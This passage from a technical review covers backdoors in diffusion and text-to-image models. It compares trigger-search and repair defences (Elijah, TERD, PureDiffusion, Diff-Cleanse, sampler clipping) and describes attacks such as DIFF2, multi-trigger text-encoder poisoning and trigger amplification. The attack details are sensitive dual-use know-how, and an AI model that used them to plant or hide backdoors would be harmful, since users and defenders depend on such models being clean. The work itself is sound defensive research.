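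In theory, the loss could make a clean model look backdoored. Near the noisiest timestep, an ideal clean denoiser treats any pattern τ as noise, so both prediction errors equal τ and cancel. The loss would then keep falling as τ grew. Mo and colleagues found that τ instead shrank towards zero on clean models, so TERD seems to rely on real denoisers making inconsistent errors when their input shifts.

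### PureDiffusion: following the trigger through many steps

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, return to Elijah's idea but calculate the right factor for each timestep. For BadDiffusion it is

λ_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 − α_t)

This simplifies to √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t), exactly the c_t in BadDiffusion's own training loss. The search then minimises

L_shift(τ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε), t) − λ_t · τ‖²

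For each update, the method adds the trigger estimate τ to random starting noise, runs the ordinary sampler to a randomly chosen timestep t, and compares the denoiser's output there with λ_t · τ. The gradient passes back through every step the sampler took. The 2024 version used the first ten of 1,000 denoising steps.

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extended the search to the first 50 steps and added a second loss, a consistency loss that compares two noise draws along the denoising path. This loss has almost the same form as TERD's but omits the term that rewards a larger τ. They ran 30 updates with the shift loss and then 500 with the consistency loss.

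| Loss used | ASR of the recovered trigger | Distance to the true trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 92.75% | 29.82 |
| Consistency only | 72.89% | 19.33 |
| Shift, then consistency | 93.12% | 18.26 |

The shift loss finds patterns that activate the backdoor, while the consistency loss brings them closer to the attacker's original trigger. A search can do well on either effectiveness or similarity to the original and poorly on the other.

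To calculate λ_t, the defender has to know which attack to expect. Truong and Le offer an alternative for defenders who don't know the model's noise schedule. The defender copies the suspect model, plants a second backdoor in the copy with their own trigger, and measures how strongly that trigger appears in the output at each timestep. This still assumes that the real attacker used a similar method. Truong and Le say that the defender cannot access the weights in this setting, but planting the backdoor and running the gradient search both require the weights, or at least a service that provides equivalent access.

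PureDiffusion's formula for TrojDiff also seems to be wrong. It assumes the ordinary sampler, which would have to remove the trigger through the denoiser's output. TrojDiff uses a modified sampler and trains the denoiser to output plain noise, so the factor should be zero. PureDiffusion still recovered TrojDiff's standard triggers to within a distance of 6.02, perhaps because the consistency loss needs no factor.

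### Three searches on the same triggers

Truong and Le ran all three methods on the same backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using triggers they chose because they expected them to be difficult. The table gives some of their 2025 results for DDPM models. Each cell gives the recovered trigger's ASR and that trigger's distance from the true one.

| Trigger and target | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
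| House, cat | 91%, 29.3 | 94%, 13.9 | 99.9%, 12.4 |
| Warning sign 1, cat | 95%, 30.3 | 97%, 13.0 | 99%, 12.8 |
| Warning sign 1, hat | 78%, 31.1 | 0%, 39.2 | 89%, 14.3 |
| Warning sign 2, cat | 12%, 36.4 | 0%, 41.2 | 79%, 22.6 |
| Stop sign, 14 pixels, hat | 28%, 38.7 | 0%, 40.3 | 91%, 15.6 |
| Stop sign, 18 pixels, hat | 0%, 40.4 | 0%, 39.9 | 69%, 26.3 |

PureDiffusion did best throughout, but its ASR fell to 69% for the larger stop sign. On score-based models, its lowest ASR was 56%, for the second warning sign, where both other methods scored zero.

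How hard a trigger is to find depends on more than its appearance. TERD recovered the first warning-sign trigger almost perfectly when the target was a cat, but failed completely when the target was a hat. The attacker used the same trigger both times, so the difference must come from the trained model or from chance in the search.

Detection was also less reliable with difficult triggers. In this table, each cell gives the share of backdoored models that the method detected, followed by the share of clean models that it correctly identified as clean.

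| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, standard | 89%, 47% | 96%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25%, 50% | 12%, 100% | 93%, 100% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8%, 68% | 6%, 86% | 76%, 96% |

Each team chose the triggers and models on which it compared its method with earlier ones, so these comparisons are not neutral. Elijah was nearly perfect in its own paper but did poorly in TERD's, and TERD was perfect in its own paper but did poorly in PureDiffusion's. PureDiffusion's scores will probably fall too when someone else chooses the triggers.

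Results also differ between Truong and Le's two papers. For the first warning sign with the hat target, Elijah's trigger had an ASR of 18.75% in the 2024 paper and 78.43% in the 2025 paper. The 2024 rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 images, but even a sample that small would very rarely produce such a large gap by chance. A different backdoored model or random start is a more likely cause. A single run of the search is therefore weak evidence about how easy a trigger is to find.

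Truong and Le also varied the poison rate from 10% to 50% for the smaller stop sign with the hat target. All three methods generally did better at higher rates, and Elijah and TERD did worst at around 10%. This is a problem for defenders because an attacker can plant a working backdoor at a low rate.

### What the search costs

A loss at a single timestep needs one forward and one backward pass per update, so Elijah's whole search on CIFAR-10 takes 100 of each. But this loss doesn't measure what the denoiser does during the rest of the generation process, when the target image appears.

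Backpropagating through several steps uses more of that evidence but takes more memory, because the computer normally has to keep the network's intermediate values for every step until the backward pass. Truong and Le used batches of 40 with ten steps in 2024, and batches of eight with up to 50 steps for the shift loss in 2025. Both setups hold up to 400 network evaluations in memory at once. The ASR of the recovered triggers rose as they included more steps.

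Even 50 steps cover only the start of the process. With the usual noise schedule, the image's weight in the noisy input is still only about 1% after the first 50 of 1,000 steps. TERD's refinement instead takes ten large steps that go all the way to a finished picture. This gives rough estimates of the target in a fifth as many steps, but they are useful only if τ is already close to a working trigger.

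TERD's search took 11 minutes for BadDiffusion, 15 for TrojDiff and 24 for VillanDiffusion on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Each search took less than 1% of the time needed to train the model from scratch. Truong and Le report that PureDiffusion's search took about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card.

The 40 seconds probably cover only the 30 updates with the shift loss. If two noise draws share a batch, TERD's full search needs about 15,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, so its BadDiffusion run took about 0.045 seconds per pair. PureDiffusion averages 25 steps per update, or about 13,000 pairs for all 530 updates. At TERD's speed, that would take around ten minutes, and the first 30 updates about half a minute. This is only a rough check because the graphics cards differ.

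Any of these searches is feasible to run once, but repeating one throughout a training loop would be slow. A defender who ran a ten-minute search before each of 1,000 weight updates would spend about a week searching, so a practical loop would have to reuse each recovered trigger for many updates or refine the previous one instead of starting again.

### Patterns that work without matching

The distance from a recovered pattern to the true trigger is hard to interpret without knowing the trigger's length, since a search that returned all zeros would be off by exactly that length. TERD missed most BadDiffusion models with difficult triggers, which means the patterns it recovered were small. Its distances of 39 to 41 in those cases are therefore probably close to the lengths of the true triggers.

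By that standard, some very poor copies of the trigger work well. In Truong and Le's 2024 tests, PureDiffusion's copy of the smaller stop sign was 38.8 away from the original, hardly closer than an empty pattern, but it produced the hat in 87.5% of images, the same rate as the true trigger. Elijah's copy was 39.7 away and produced the hat in 50% of images.

A recovered pattern can activate the backdoor more often than the original trigger. For the first warning sign with the cat target, the true trigger had an ASR of 62.5%, compared with 93.75% for Elijah's pattern and 100% for PureDiffusion's. Truong and Le suggest that the recovered patterns have less visual detail, which makes them easier for the model to recognise.

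In 2025 they turned this into an attack. They started from the real trigger and optimised it against the backdoored model with the shift loss. After five epochs of backdoor training, the optimised trigger worked about as well as the original did after 100. After 20 epochs, it reached 100%.

This is encouraging for adversarial training, because the inner search is supposed to find the strongest perturbation, whether or not the attacker chose it. But several patterns can activate the same backdoor. In one experiment, An and colleagues trained a model against a recovered trigger for 20 updates without any clean images. The true trigger stopped working, but Elijah then found another pattern that still produced the target.

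### Searches that find nothing, and false alarms

A gradient search can also find a pattern that satisfies its loss without activating the backdoor. TERD's 0% results look like this kind of failure. A failed TERD search on a backdoored model can look the same as a successful one on a clean model, because both return a small τ. *BadRSSD* (2026) reports that TERD also fails against its attack, which has no fixed patch to recover.

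The opposite mistake is to find a suspicious pattern in a clean model. Jiang and colleagues ran into this when they built their own search around loss of diversity. They generate a batch of images with τ, convert each into a list of features with CLIP, an image-recognition model, and minimise

1 − average cosine similarity between the images

Jiang and colleagues found that clean models also have patterns, which they call natural triggers, that make all the models' images alike. These images are usually noise or a single flat colour, whereas attackers normally choose a recognisable picture. The researchers therefore added a penalty for images whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is extremely high or low.

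| Attack | Detection accuracy, similarity only | Detection accuracy, with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 65% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 51% | 97% |
| TrojDiff | 75% | 100% |

Without the penalty, detection was little better than guessing for VillanDiffusion. The penalty assumes that the attacker's target doesn't look like noise, so a target that did could evade detection. The search is also slow for BadDiffusion, because each of up to 100 updates generates a batch with the full 1,000 steps. The search saves memory by approximating the gradient from the noising formula instead of backpropagating through those steps.

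Elijah often raised false alarms in other researchers' tests. An and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 5% of clean models, but when Mo and colleagues set them using only clean models, Elijah wrongly flagged between 32% and 50%.

### Which failures matter for training

A defender can tolerate more errors in a recovered trigger when training against it than when using it to identify the attack. An exact copy matters for TERD's noise filter, which compares each input with the recovered trigger. For training, the recovered trigger mainly needs to affect the same parts of the network as the real one. Jiang and colleagues found that even recovered triggers with little effect on the generated images could identify which parts of the network to prune, and that pruning those parts removed the backdoor. Training against such weak triggers might be less effective, because pruning uses the trigger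 only to choose what to remove.

False alarms are also less serious. If the model is clean, training against a harmless pattern wastes computation and may reduce image quality somewhat, but the model still has no backdoor. The defender could skip detection and train against whatever the search returns.

An empty result, τ = 0, is much worse, because training on it is the same as ordinary training and the defender may believe that the model is clean. Trying several random starts or several values of the shift factor would reduce this risk, and takes little compute when the search uses a single timestep.

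The most important result is that several trigger patterns work. If training against one leaves another active, the defender has to search the repaired model again and keep alternating between training and searching until new searches find no working pattern. The full min-max method would do this, but it would stop too early if the search missed a pattern that still worked.

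## Experiments that repair a backdoored model

After a search returns a pattern, the defender can train the model to stop responding to it. Elijah does this, and it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero or nearly zero for every attack tested. It searches only once, so it tests only one round of the min-max method. Other repairs search over the model's weights, prune parts of the network or change the sampler. Some involve no search, which helps show what the search contributes.

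### Elijah's removal loss

An and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the suspect denoiser, ε_f, and train the original, ε_θ, on the sum of three terms:

L_trigger = E ‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖

L_clean = E ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖

L_data = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖²

The first term trains the denoiser to match, on noise containing the recovered trigger τ, the frozen copy's output for the same noise without τ. The second keeps the denoiser's output for ordinary noise unchanged. The third is the usual training loss on clean images, at all timesteps. Without the frozen copy, the model could instead lower the first term by changing its output for ordinary noise to match its output for triggered noise.

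L_trigger is an invariance target. It trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, which is wrong for a denoiser. Given ε + r at the noisiest timestep, a clean model outputs ε + r and a BadDiffusion model outputs about ε + r/2. L_trigger moves the BadDiffusion model's output to ε, further from the clean model's. An equivariant version would use ‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T) − τ‖ and move the output the same distance in the opposite direction, to about ε + r. An and colleagues tested only the invariant version.

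The ASR cannot show whether this choice matters, because it only counts images that resemble the attacker's target, so a ruined image counts as a successful repair. If the denoiser learned to ignore the trigger at every timestep, the sampler would never subtract it. Each step also divides the image by √α_t, so the trigger would be about 157 times stronger by the end, and the user would get a badly distorted image instead of the attacker's target.

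Elijah removed TrojDiff's backdoor even though L_trigger should have had almost nothing to correct, since TrojDiff already trains the denoiser to output ε when the trigger is present. One possible reason is that TrojDiff can also rescale the noise. Elijah's training inputs do not reproduce this rescaling, so the training may have disturbed the response that the attack relies on.

The first two terms use only the noisiest timestep. A sampling step at that timestep subtracts about 2% of the denoiser's output. Correcting that one step would change the next input by only about 1% of a BadDiffusion trigger, and the other 999 steps could still lead to the target. The repair therefore depends on the change spreading to other timesteps through the weights they share, and the results suggest that it did spread.

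### What the repair achieved

An and colleagues report relative changes instead of the scores before and after. A change of −100% in ASR means the trigger no longer produced the target.

| Attack and model | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −100% | +3% |
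| VillanDiffusion, score-based, CIFAR-10 | −96% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion, other fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | −100% | +17% |

FID increases by 3% on average, but that average includes a large improvement in the latent model. Without that row, the average increase is about 8.5%. Each FID is computed from only 2,048 images, so small differences mean little.

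The repair needs clean images for L_data. An and colleagues used either 10% of the real training set or the same number of images generated by the suspect model. The ASR fell equally fast with both, and FID changed similarly. A defender with no data can therefore generate a training set with the suspect model.

Fine-tuning on the clean images alone left the ASR close to 100% throughout 40 epochs, whereas Elijah's full loss brought it to zero within five. Ordinary further training therefore does not remove the backdoor. An and colleagues did not train a model against an arbitrary pattern with the same loss, so their results do not show that the recovered trigger has to be accurate. That missing comparison could matter, because in the classifier experiments of Geiping and colleagues, patches cut at random from other images worked much better than optimised ones.

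Results on the VillanDiffusion attack also make it unclear how accurate the trigger needs to be. The triggers Elijah recovered rarely or never worked in Jiang and colleagues' tests, yet An and colleagues report near-complete removal of the backdoor for the same attack. Either An and colleagues' searches found better triggers, or the repair works even with a poor trigger.

Elijah also removed BadDiffusion backdoors completely at every poison rate from 5% to 90%. FID changed by between −11% and +20%, with no clear pattern. Against TrojDiff with white-square triggers from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels, Elijah raised FID by 2% to 11%.

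An and colleagues do not say how long the repair takes, but their algorithm shows how much computation it needs. Each update runs the trained denoiser three times and the frozen copy once, then backpropagates through the three runs of the trained denoiser. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 images, so five epochs at a batch size of 128 would be about 200 updates. That is 800 forward and 600 backward passes, which is a small amount of computation by the standards of diffusion training.

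### From one round to a full loop

Elijah searches for τ, fixes it and then trains the weights. The full min-max method would keep alternating between the two. For a trigger in the starting noise, the loop could work like this:

1. Fix the weights. Start τ at random and take K gradient steps to find a pattern that activates a backdoor.
2. Generate a small batch of images with τ in the starting noise to check whether it works.
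3. Add τ to a list of all the patterns found so far.
4. Make U weight updates. Each one uses the ordinary loss on clean images and the equivariance error on inputs that contain a pattern from the list.
5. Return to step 1. Stop when several searches in a row, from different random starts, find no working pattern.

The list keeps a later repair from undoing an earlier one. The stopping rule is only as reliable as the search.

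A min-max objective maximises and minimises the same loss. Elijah searches for a pattern that produces the output shift expected from known attacks, while its repair step minimises a different loss. Alternating the two steps would follow the structure of min-max training, but failing to find a pattern would not bound the repaired model's worst-case loss.

This compute estimate assumes K = 100 search steps, U = 200 weight updates per round and ten rounds. A search at the noisiest timestep uses 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Checking the pattern with the standard sampler takes 1,000 forward passes, and the repair takes 400 forward and 400 backward passes. One round therefore needs 1,500 forward and 500 backward passes. The table compares this with other designs. The row for longer searches uses the earlier estimate for PureDiffusion, about 13,000 pairs of passes per search. Batch sizes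 differ between steps, so the totals are only a rough guide to running time.

| Design | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah, one round | 1,900 | 700 |
| Ten rounds, search at one timestep | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten rounds, search through many timesteps | 144,000 | 134,000 |
| New 100-step search before each of 2,000 updates | 204,000 | 204,000 |
| Ordinary training from scratch, for comparison | 156,000 | 156,000 |

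The last row assumes the 400 epochs at a batch size of 128 that Chou and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Ten rounds with a search that needs little computation would take a small fraction of that work. Searching through many timesteps would take nearly as much computation as training a new model, and searching again before every update, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, would take more than that. In either case, a defender with enough clean data to train from scratch would have little reason to repair the old model.

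No published study appears to have run the full loop against triggers in the starting noise. The closest test is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which An and colleagues left out the clean-data loss, L_data, and a second search found another working pattern. They did not train against that pattern. They thought more updates might solve the problem but would harm image quality, so they added L_data instead. They do not report a second search on models repaired with all three terms, so it is unclear whether those models still respond to other patterns.

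### Searching over weights instead of inputs

An adversarial search can change the model's weights instead of its input. Wu and Wang (2021) used this idea in adversarial neuron pruning, a defence for classifiers. A backdoored classifier tends to predict the attacker's target class when its neurons are slightly disturbed, even with no trigger in the image. The inner search looks for the disturbance that raises the loss most. It changes neuron k, with weights w_k, bias b_k and input h, to

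output = σ((1 + δ_k) · w_k·h + (1 + ξ_k) · b_k)

where σ is the neuron's activation function and δ_k and ξ_k stay within a perturbation budget. The outer step then learns which neurons to switch off so that the loss stays low despite the disturbance.

Unlike searching for a trigger, this approach would not require the defender of a diffusion model to guess the trigger's size or shape, or how the attack shifts the denoiser's output. A large patch would be no harder to deal with than a small one.

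Chou and colleagues adapted the search to BadDiffusion, but perturbations relative to the original weights made the gradients explode. They therefore replaced the multipliers (1 + δ_k) and (1 + ξ_k) with free values and limited their size. With a budget of 4, a neuron's weighted input can become four times as strong instead of changing by a few per cent. They also replaced the original optimiser, which performed poorly, with Adam.

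They used the search to expose the backdoor, not to prune the model. They measured the mean squared error between the disturbed model's images and the attacker's real target. The table shows how this error changed in models with a 50% poison rate.

| Learning rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.071 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
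| 0.00005 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.047 |

The best result in any of Chou and colleagues' tests was an error of 0.013, which rose to 0.106 one epoch later in the same run. Five of the nine runs with results for each epoch ended at exactly 0.106, and they show that the output in one of these had collapsed to a black image. A clean model given the trigger also has an error of 0.106 for one of their targets, a small pattern in the corner of the picture, so the models in these five runs had probably stopped producing the target altogether.

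Even 0.013 is not a close match, since the real trigger gives an error below 0.0001 at this poison rate. A defender would also find it hard to stop at the best epoch, because calculating the error requires the target image. They would have to look at the output after each epoch and notice a recognisable picture before it disappeared.

Larger budgets usually helped, and the largest gave the lowest error in seven of the nine combinations of poison rate and learning rate. But with 5% poisoning and the highest learning rate, the error rose from 0.027 to 0.060 as the budget grew from 1 to 4.

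Much of this instability may arise because a denoiser has no short list of possible outputs, so disturbing its weights can make it fail in many ways, including by producing a black image. These experiments did not test pruning, so they do not rule it out as a repair, but they suggest that the most damaging disturbance of the weights does not reliably reveal the backdoor.

### Pruning the channels that respond to the trigger

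Jiang and colleagues had more success with pruning when they used a recovered trigger to decide what to remove. Their method, Diff-Cleanse, first searches for a trigger that makes the generated images alike. It then scores every channel, a group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs, by estimating how much the loss would change if those weights were zero:

importance = Σ_k |θ_k · ∂L/∂θ_k|

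The sum covers all the weights θ_k in the channel. The method calculates each channel's score once with clean inputs and once with triggered inputs, using only the noisiest 5% of timesteps, and removes the channels whose two scores differ most. It then fine-tunes the pruned model for 40 epochs on images generated by the suspect model, while also training it to match the unpruned model's predictions on clean inputs, much as in Elijah's second term. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, FID rose by 3.96 points with this matching and by 5.81 without it.

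The comparison was with Diff-Pruning, an existing method for shrinking diffusion models. It removes the channels that matter least for clean images and does not search for a trigger. Both methods reduced the ASR to about zero when they removed enough channels. The table shows how this affected FID.

| Attack and model | Rise in FID, no trigger search | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 8.37 | 3.50 |
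| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 8.03 | 3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based, CIFAR-10 | 7.89 | 3.62 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent, CelebA-HQ | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | 6.44 | 4.05 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | 8.49 | 2.84 |

Diff-Cleanse had to remove only 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer, while pruning without a trigger had to remove between 5% and 13%. When Diff-Pruning removed 2%, the backdoor remained almost intact. The backdoor can therefore be removed without searching for the trigger, but the search roughly halves the loss of image quality.

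Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest amount of pruning that removed each backdoor, and measured the ASR with the attacker's real trigger. A defender doesn't have that trigger. They could check progress with the recovered trigger instead, but this could mislead them if the recovered trigger stops working before the real one does.

How the pruning removes channels also matters. When Jiang and colleagues set trigger-sensitive channels to zero but left them in the network, the backdoor changed instead of disappearing. The target image appeared even in pictures generated without the trigger, which made the model worse for ordinary users. Backdoors also often returned during fine-tuning after this kind of pruning. Removing the channels from the network avoided both problems, perhaps because later training cannot restore weights that no longer exist.

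The search took little of the total time. On one V100, an older data-centre graphics card, the stages took this long for CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | Trigger search | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 8.4 minutes | 1 minute | 40 minutes | 25 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 5.2 minutes | 1 minute | 43 minutes | 51 hours |
| TrojDiff | 2.2 minutes | 1 minute | 38 minutes | 18 hours |

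The search took between 5% and 17% of the repair time, and the whole repair took less than 4% of the time needed to train the model. Repeating the repair ten times for BadDiffusion would take roughly eight hours, most of it spent on fine-tuning. Shorter fine-tuning between rounds would therefore save more time than a faster search.

Elijah seems to harm image quality less than Diff-Cleanse. It left the average FID of BadDiffusion models on CIFAR-10 unchanged, whereas Diff-Cleanse added 3.5 points, a large increase for models that typically score around 10. However, the two teams tested different models and calculated FID from different numbers of images, and neither ran both repairs on the same models.

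### Clipping the image during generation

The cheapest repair leaves the weights alone. Chou and colleagues discovered by accident that a small change to the sampler weakens BadDiffusion. At each step, the sampler works out the clean image that the predicted noise implies and cuts any pixel value outside the normal range back to −1 or 1:

x̂_0 = clip((x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t))/√ᾱ_t, −1, 1)

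It then takes the next step from this clipped estimate:

x_{t−1} = (√α_t(1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t)) · x_t + (√ᾱ_{t−1} · β_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) · x̂_0 + σ_t · z

Without the clipping, this is the standard DDPM step in another form. (The published version has a minus sign before the second term, which must be a misprint.)

Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger and returns the process to its normal path, and the formulas support this. At the noisiest timestep, a BadDiffusion denoiser leaves half of the trigger out of its noise prediction. Dividing that half by √ᾱ_T, about 0.006, gives an implied image with values around 80 times those of the trigger. The unclipped sampler uses these values to keep the trigger at nearly full strength from one step to the next. Clipping removes them, so the trigger shrinks by about 1% per step. It falls to half its strength after about 70 steps and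 to 38% after 100, when the attacker's path requires 98%. By then, an ideal denoiser would have stopped responding to the trigger.

The table gives results for the grey-box trigger. It includes structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Target and poison rate | Error, without and with clipping | SSIM, without and with clipping | FID, without and with clipping |
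|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, 10% | 0.0026, 0.053 | 0.96, 0.28 | 10.98, 10.95 |
| Corner, 20% | 0.00015, 0.050 | 1.00, 0.33 | 12.86, 12.99 |
| Corner, 50% | 0.00002, 0.039 | 1.00, 0.46 | 20.10, 19.85 |
| Hat, 20% | 0.00001, 0.109 | 1.00, 0.28 | 8.89, 8.90 |
| Hat, 50% | 0.00001, 0.101 | 1.00, 0.33 | 10.25, 10.11 |

Clipping made the error thousands of times larger in most of these cases and had no real effect on FID. For the hat at 10% poisoning, the true error with clipping is probably about 0.1 rather than the published 0.001, because the SSIM for that model is 0.28, the same as at 20%.

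However, some of the target remains. A clean model with clipping has an SSIM of only 0.07 for the corner target and 0.03 for the hat, far below the backdoored models' scores. For the corner target, the remaining similarity grows with the poison rate. Real denoisers evidently still respond somewhat to a weakened trigger. This hardly matters for a harmless hat, but a partly visible illegal or abusive picture could still cause problems.

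Clipping also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it protects only people who use the modified sampler. It makes sense as a precaution while a defender repairs the model, because it takes almost no extra compute, but later attacks show that it can fail.

### What the search adds

The value of searching for the trigger depends on the repair that follows. The search seems to determine whether fine-tuning works, since 40 epochs on clean data had no effect on a backdoor that Elijah removed in five. Before pruning, a search of a few minutes reduces the damage to image quality. Clipping needs no search but gives only partial and temporary protection.

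These benefits all come from a first search. It is largely unknown what a second or tenth search would add, though repeated searching is what separates adversarial training from a one-off repair. The ASR figures for Elijah and Diff-Cleanse were measured with the attacker's original trigger, so they cannot show how many other patterns still activate the backdoor. A defender could find out with little compute by running new searches on the repaired models, without further training.

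### DIFF2: a trigger that is not in the noise

Every repair so far deals with a trigger in the starting noise. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, place the trigger in a photograph instead. Their attack, DIFF2, targets diffusion models that purify photographs before a classifier sees them. It has two stages:

1. Find one pattern r that makes a classifier fail when the attacker blends it faintly into any photograph x, giving x_r = 0.95 · x + 0.05 · r.
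2. Fine-tune the diffusion model with the ordinary denoising loss on both clean and blended photographs.

The second stage trains the denoiser to keep the pattern as part of the picture, so purification leaves it in place. On CIFAR-10 with a DDPM purifier, the classifier got 11.6% of triggered photographs wrong when the purifier was clean and 81.7% wrong when it was backdoored. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%, and accuracy under ordinary adversarial attacks from 86.3% to 84.5%, so a user who tested the backdoored purifier in the normal way would notice little.

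DIFF2 uses the standard loss, so the attacker does not need to control the training code. An attacker who altered only 1% of the victim's fine-tuning data reached an attack success rate of 74.9%. Unlike BadDiffusion, DIFF2 therefore threatens a defender who trains their own model.

Elijah's repair would probably fail against DIFF2. Li and colleagues argue this from Elijah's design but did not test it. Two further reasons follow from the formulas. First, Elijah searches for the pattern at the noisiest timestep, where blending it in shifts the input by only about 0.03% of the difference between the pattern and the photograph. Second, Elijah's removal loss rewards the denoiser for predicting the same noise with and without the pattern, which DIFF2 already trains it to do.

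The equivariance target would oppose the backdoor by treating the pattern as noise, but it would also blur the photographs. By default, the purifier adds noise only up to timestep 75. Under the earlier Gaussian model of pixel values, the best denoiser at that level treats only about 21% of a perturbation as noise, because the rest could be real detail. Training the purifier to remove every perturbation completely would therefore remove real detail too. Training it against the recovered pattern alone should do less harm, but nobody has tested this.

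Li and colleagues tested adversarial training on the classifier, not the diffusion model. They trained several classifiers against PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value and placed them after the backdoored purifier. The untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while the targeted attack has to produce one particular label out of ten.

| Attack and classifier | Clean accuracy, ordinary and adversarial training | ASR, ordinary and adversarial training |
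|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 87.5%, 80.2% | 78.6%, 22.2% |
| Untargeted, DenseNet-121 | 88.3%, 82.2% | 78.4%, 22.7% |
| Untargeted, vision transformer | 86.7%, 73.5% | 35.4%, 28.4% |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 88.2%, 80.1% | 67.5%, 10.0% |
| Targeted, DenseNet-121 | 84.9%, 82.5% | 75.4%, 11.9% |
| Targeted, vision transformer | 85.9%, 72.8% | 10.4%, 10.1% |

The defence worked better than it appears from the untargeted figures. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 19.8% of clean photographs, so the trigger adds only about two points to its error rate. In the targeted attack, the ASR fell to about the 10% that random guessing would give. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by two to eight points for the first two networks and by 13 for the transformer, which the attack had affected much less.

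The trigger can change a pixel by up to about 13/255, but adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 still made it ineffective. Gao and colleagues also found that the training budget did not need to cover the whole trigger. An attacker who prepares for this defence can undo much of its effect.

Another defence, re-projection, moves the purified photograph back to within 8/255 of the original at every pixel. The attack success rate stayed at 85.6%, which is unsurprising because the original already contains the trigger. Re-projection also restored much of what the purifier was supposed to remove, and accuracy on ordinary adversarial photographs fell to 33.4%.

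## Triggers in the prompt: experiments on text-to-image models

A text-to-image model takes a written prompt as well as starting noise, so an attacker can use a word or phrase as the trigger. Unlike a noise trigger, a text trigger only has to appear in the prompt, and it can even be an invisible character.

No published study appears to run a min-max loop against unknown triggers in the prompt. The closest working examples come from concept erasure, which removes a known subject, such as nudity or a celebrity's face, from a trained model. Some erasure methods repeatedly search for prompts that bring the subject back and train the model against them. One team has tried these methods on backdoored models. The search helped against some of the backdoors, but others survived.

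### How a prompt reaches the denoiser

Stable Diffusion, the model in most of these experiments, reads a prompt in two stages. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into an embedding c, a list of vectors. The encoder comes from CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions together. The denoiser then reads c through its cross-attention layers:

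K = W_k · c, V = W_v · c, output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q describes the partly denoised image, d is the dimension of its vectors, and W_k and W_v are learned matrices. The softmax turns the match between each part of the image and each token into a weight, so each part draws mostly on the tokens that match it best.

Attackers have planted triggers in all of these components. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, describe one attack that fine-tunes the text encoder until the trigger has the same embedding as the target, another that trains the denoiser, and a third, EvilEdit, that uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention matrices without training. Their own attack put 500 trigger-target pairs from eight simulated attackers into one model, with an ASR of about 95%, so a defender who finds one trigger could have hundreds left to find.

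### Searching over embeddings instead of words

Gradient search needs an input that can change by small amounts, but a prompt changes by whole tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. A defender could try each one as a trigger, but there are about 2.4 billion pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

The usual workaround is to search over embeddings. The defender replaces a token's vector with one that can take any values, and adjusts it by gradient descent. *Finding DoRI* used such a search to find memorised pictures, and *VisualErase* (2026) describes a similar shift from words to embeddings in attacks on erased models. The resulting vector may not match any real word, so the search covers everything a user could type but can also find weaknesses that no typed prompt would reach. Training against those may reduce image quality for little benefit.

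Text makes the training target simpler. A meaningless word τ in a prompt s leaves the denoiser's noisy input unchanged, so the correct output is the one for the same prompt without the word:

ε_θ(x_t | s + τ) = ε_θ(x_t | s)

This is an invariance target, which is right for prompt triggers only when they have no meaning of their own. It is wrong for noise triggers.

### AdvUnlearn: a working loop for a known concept

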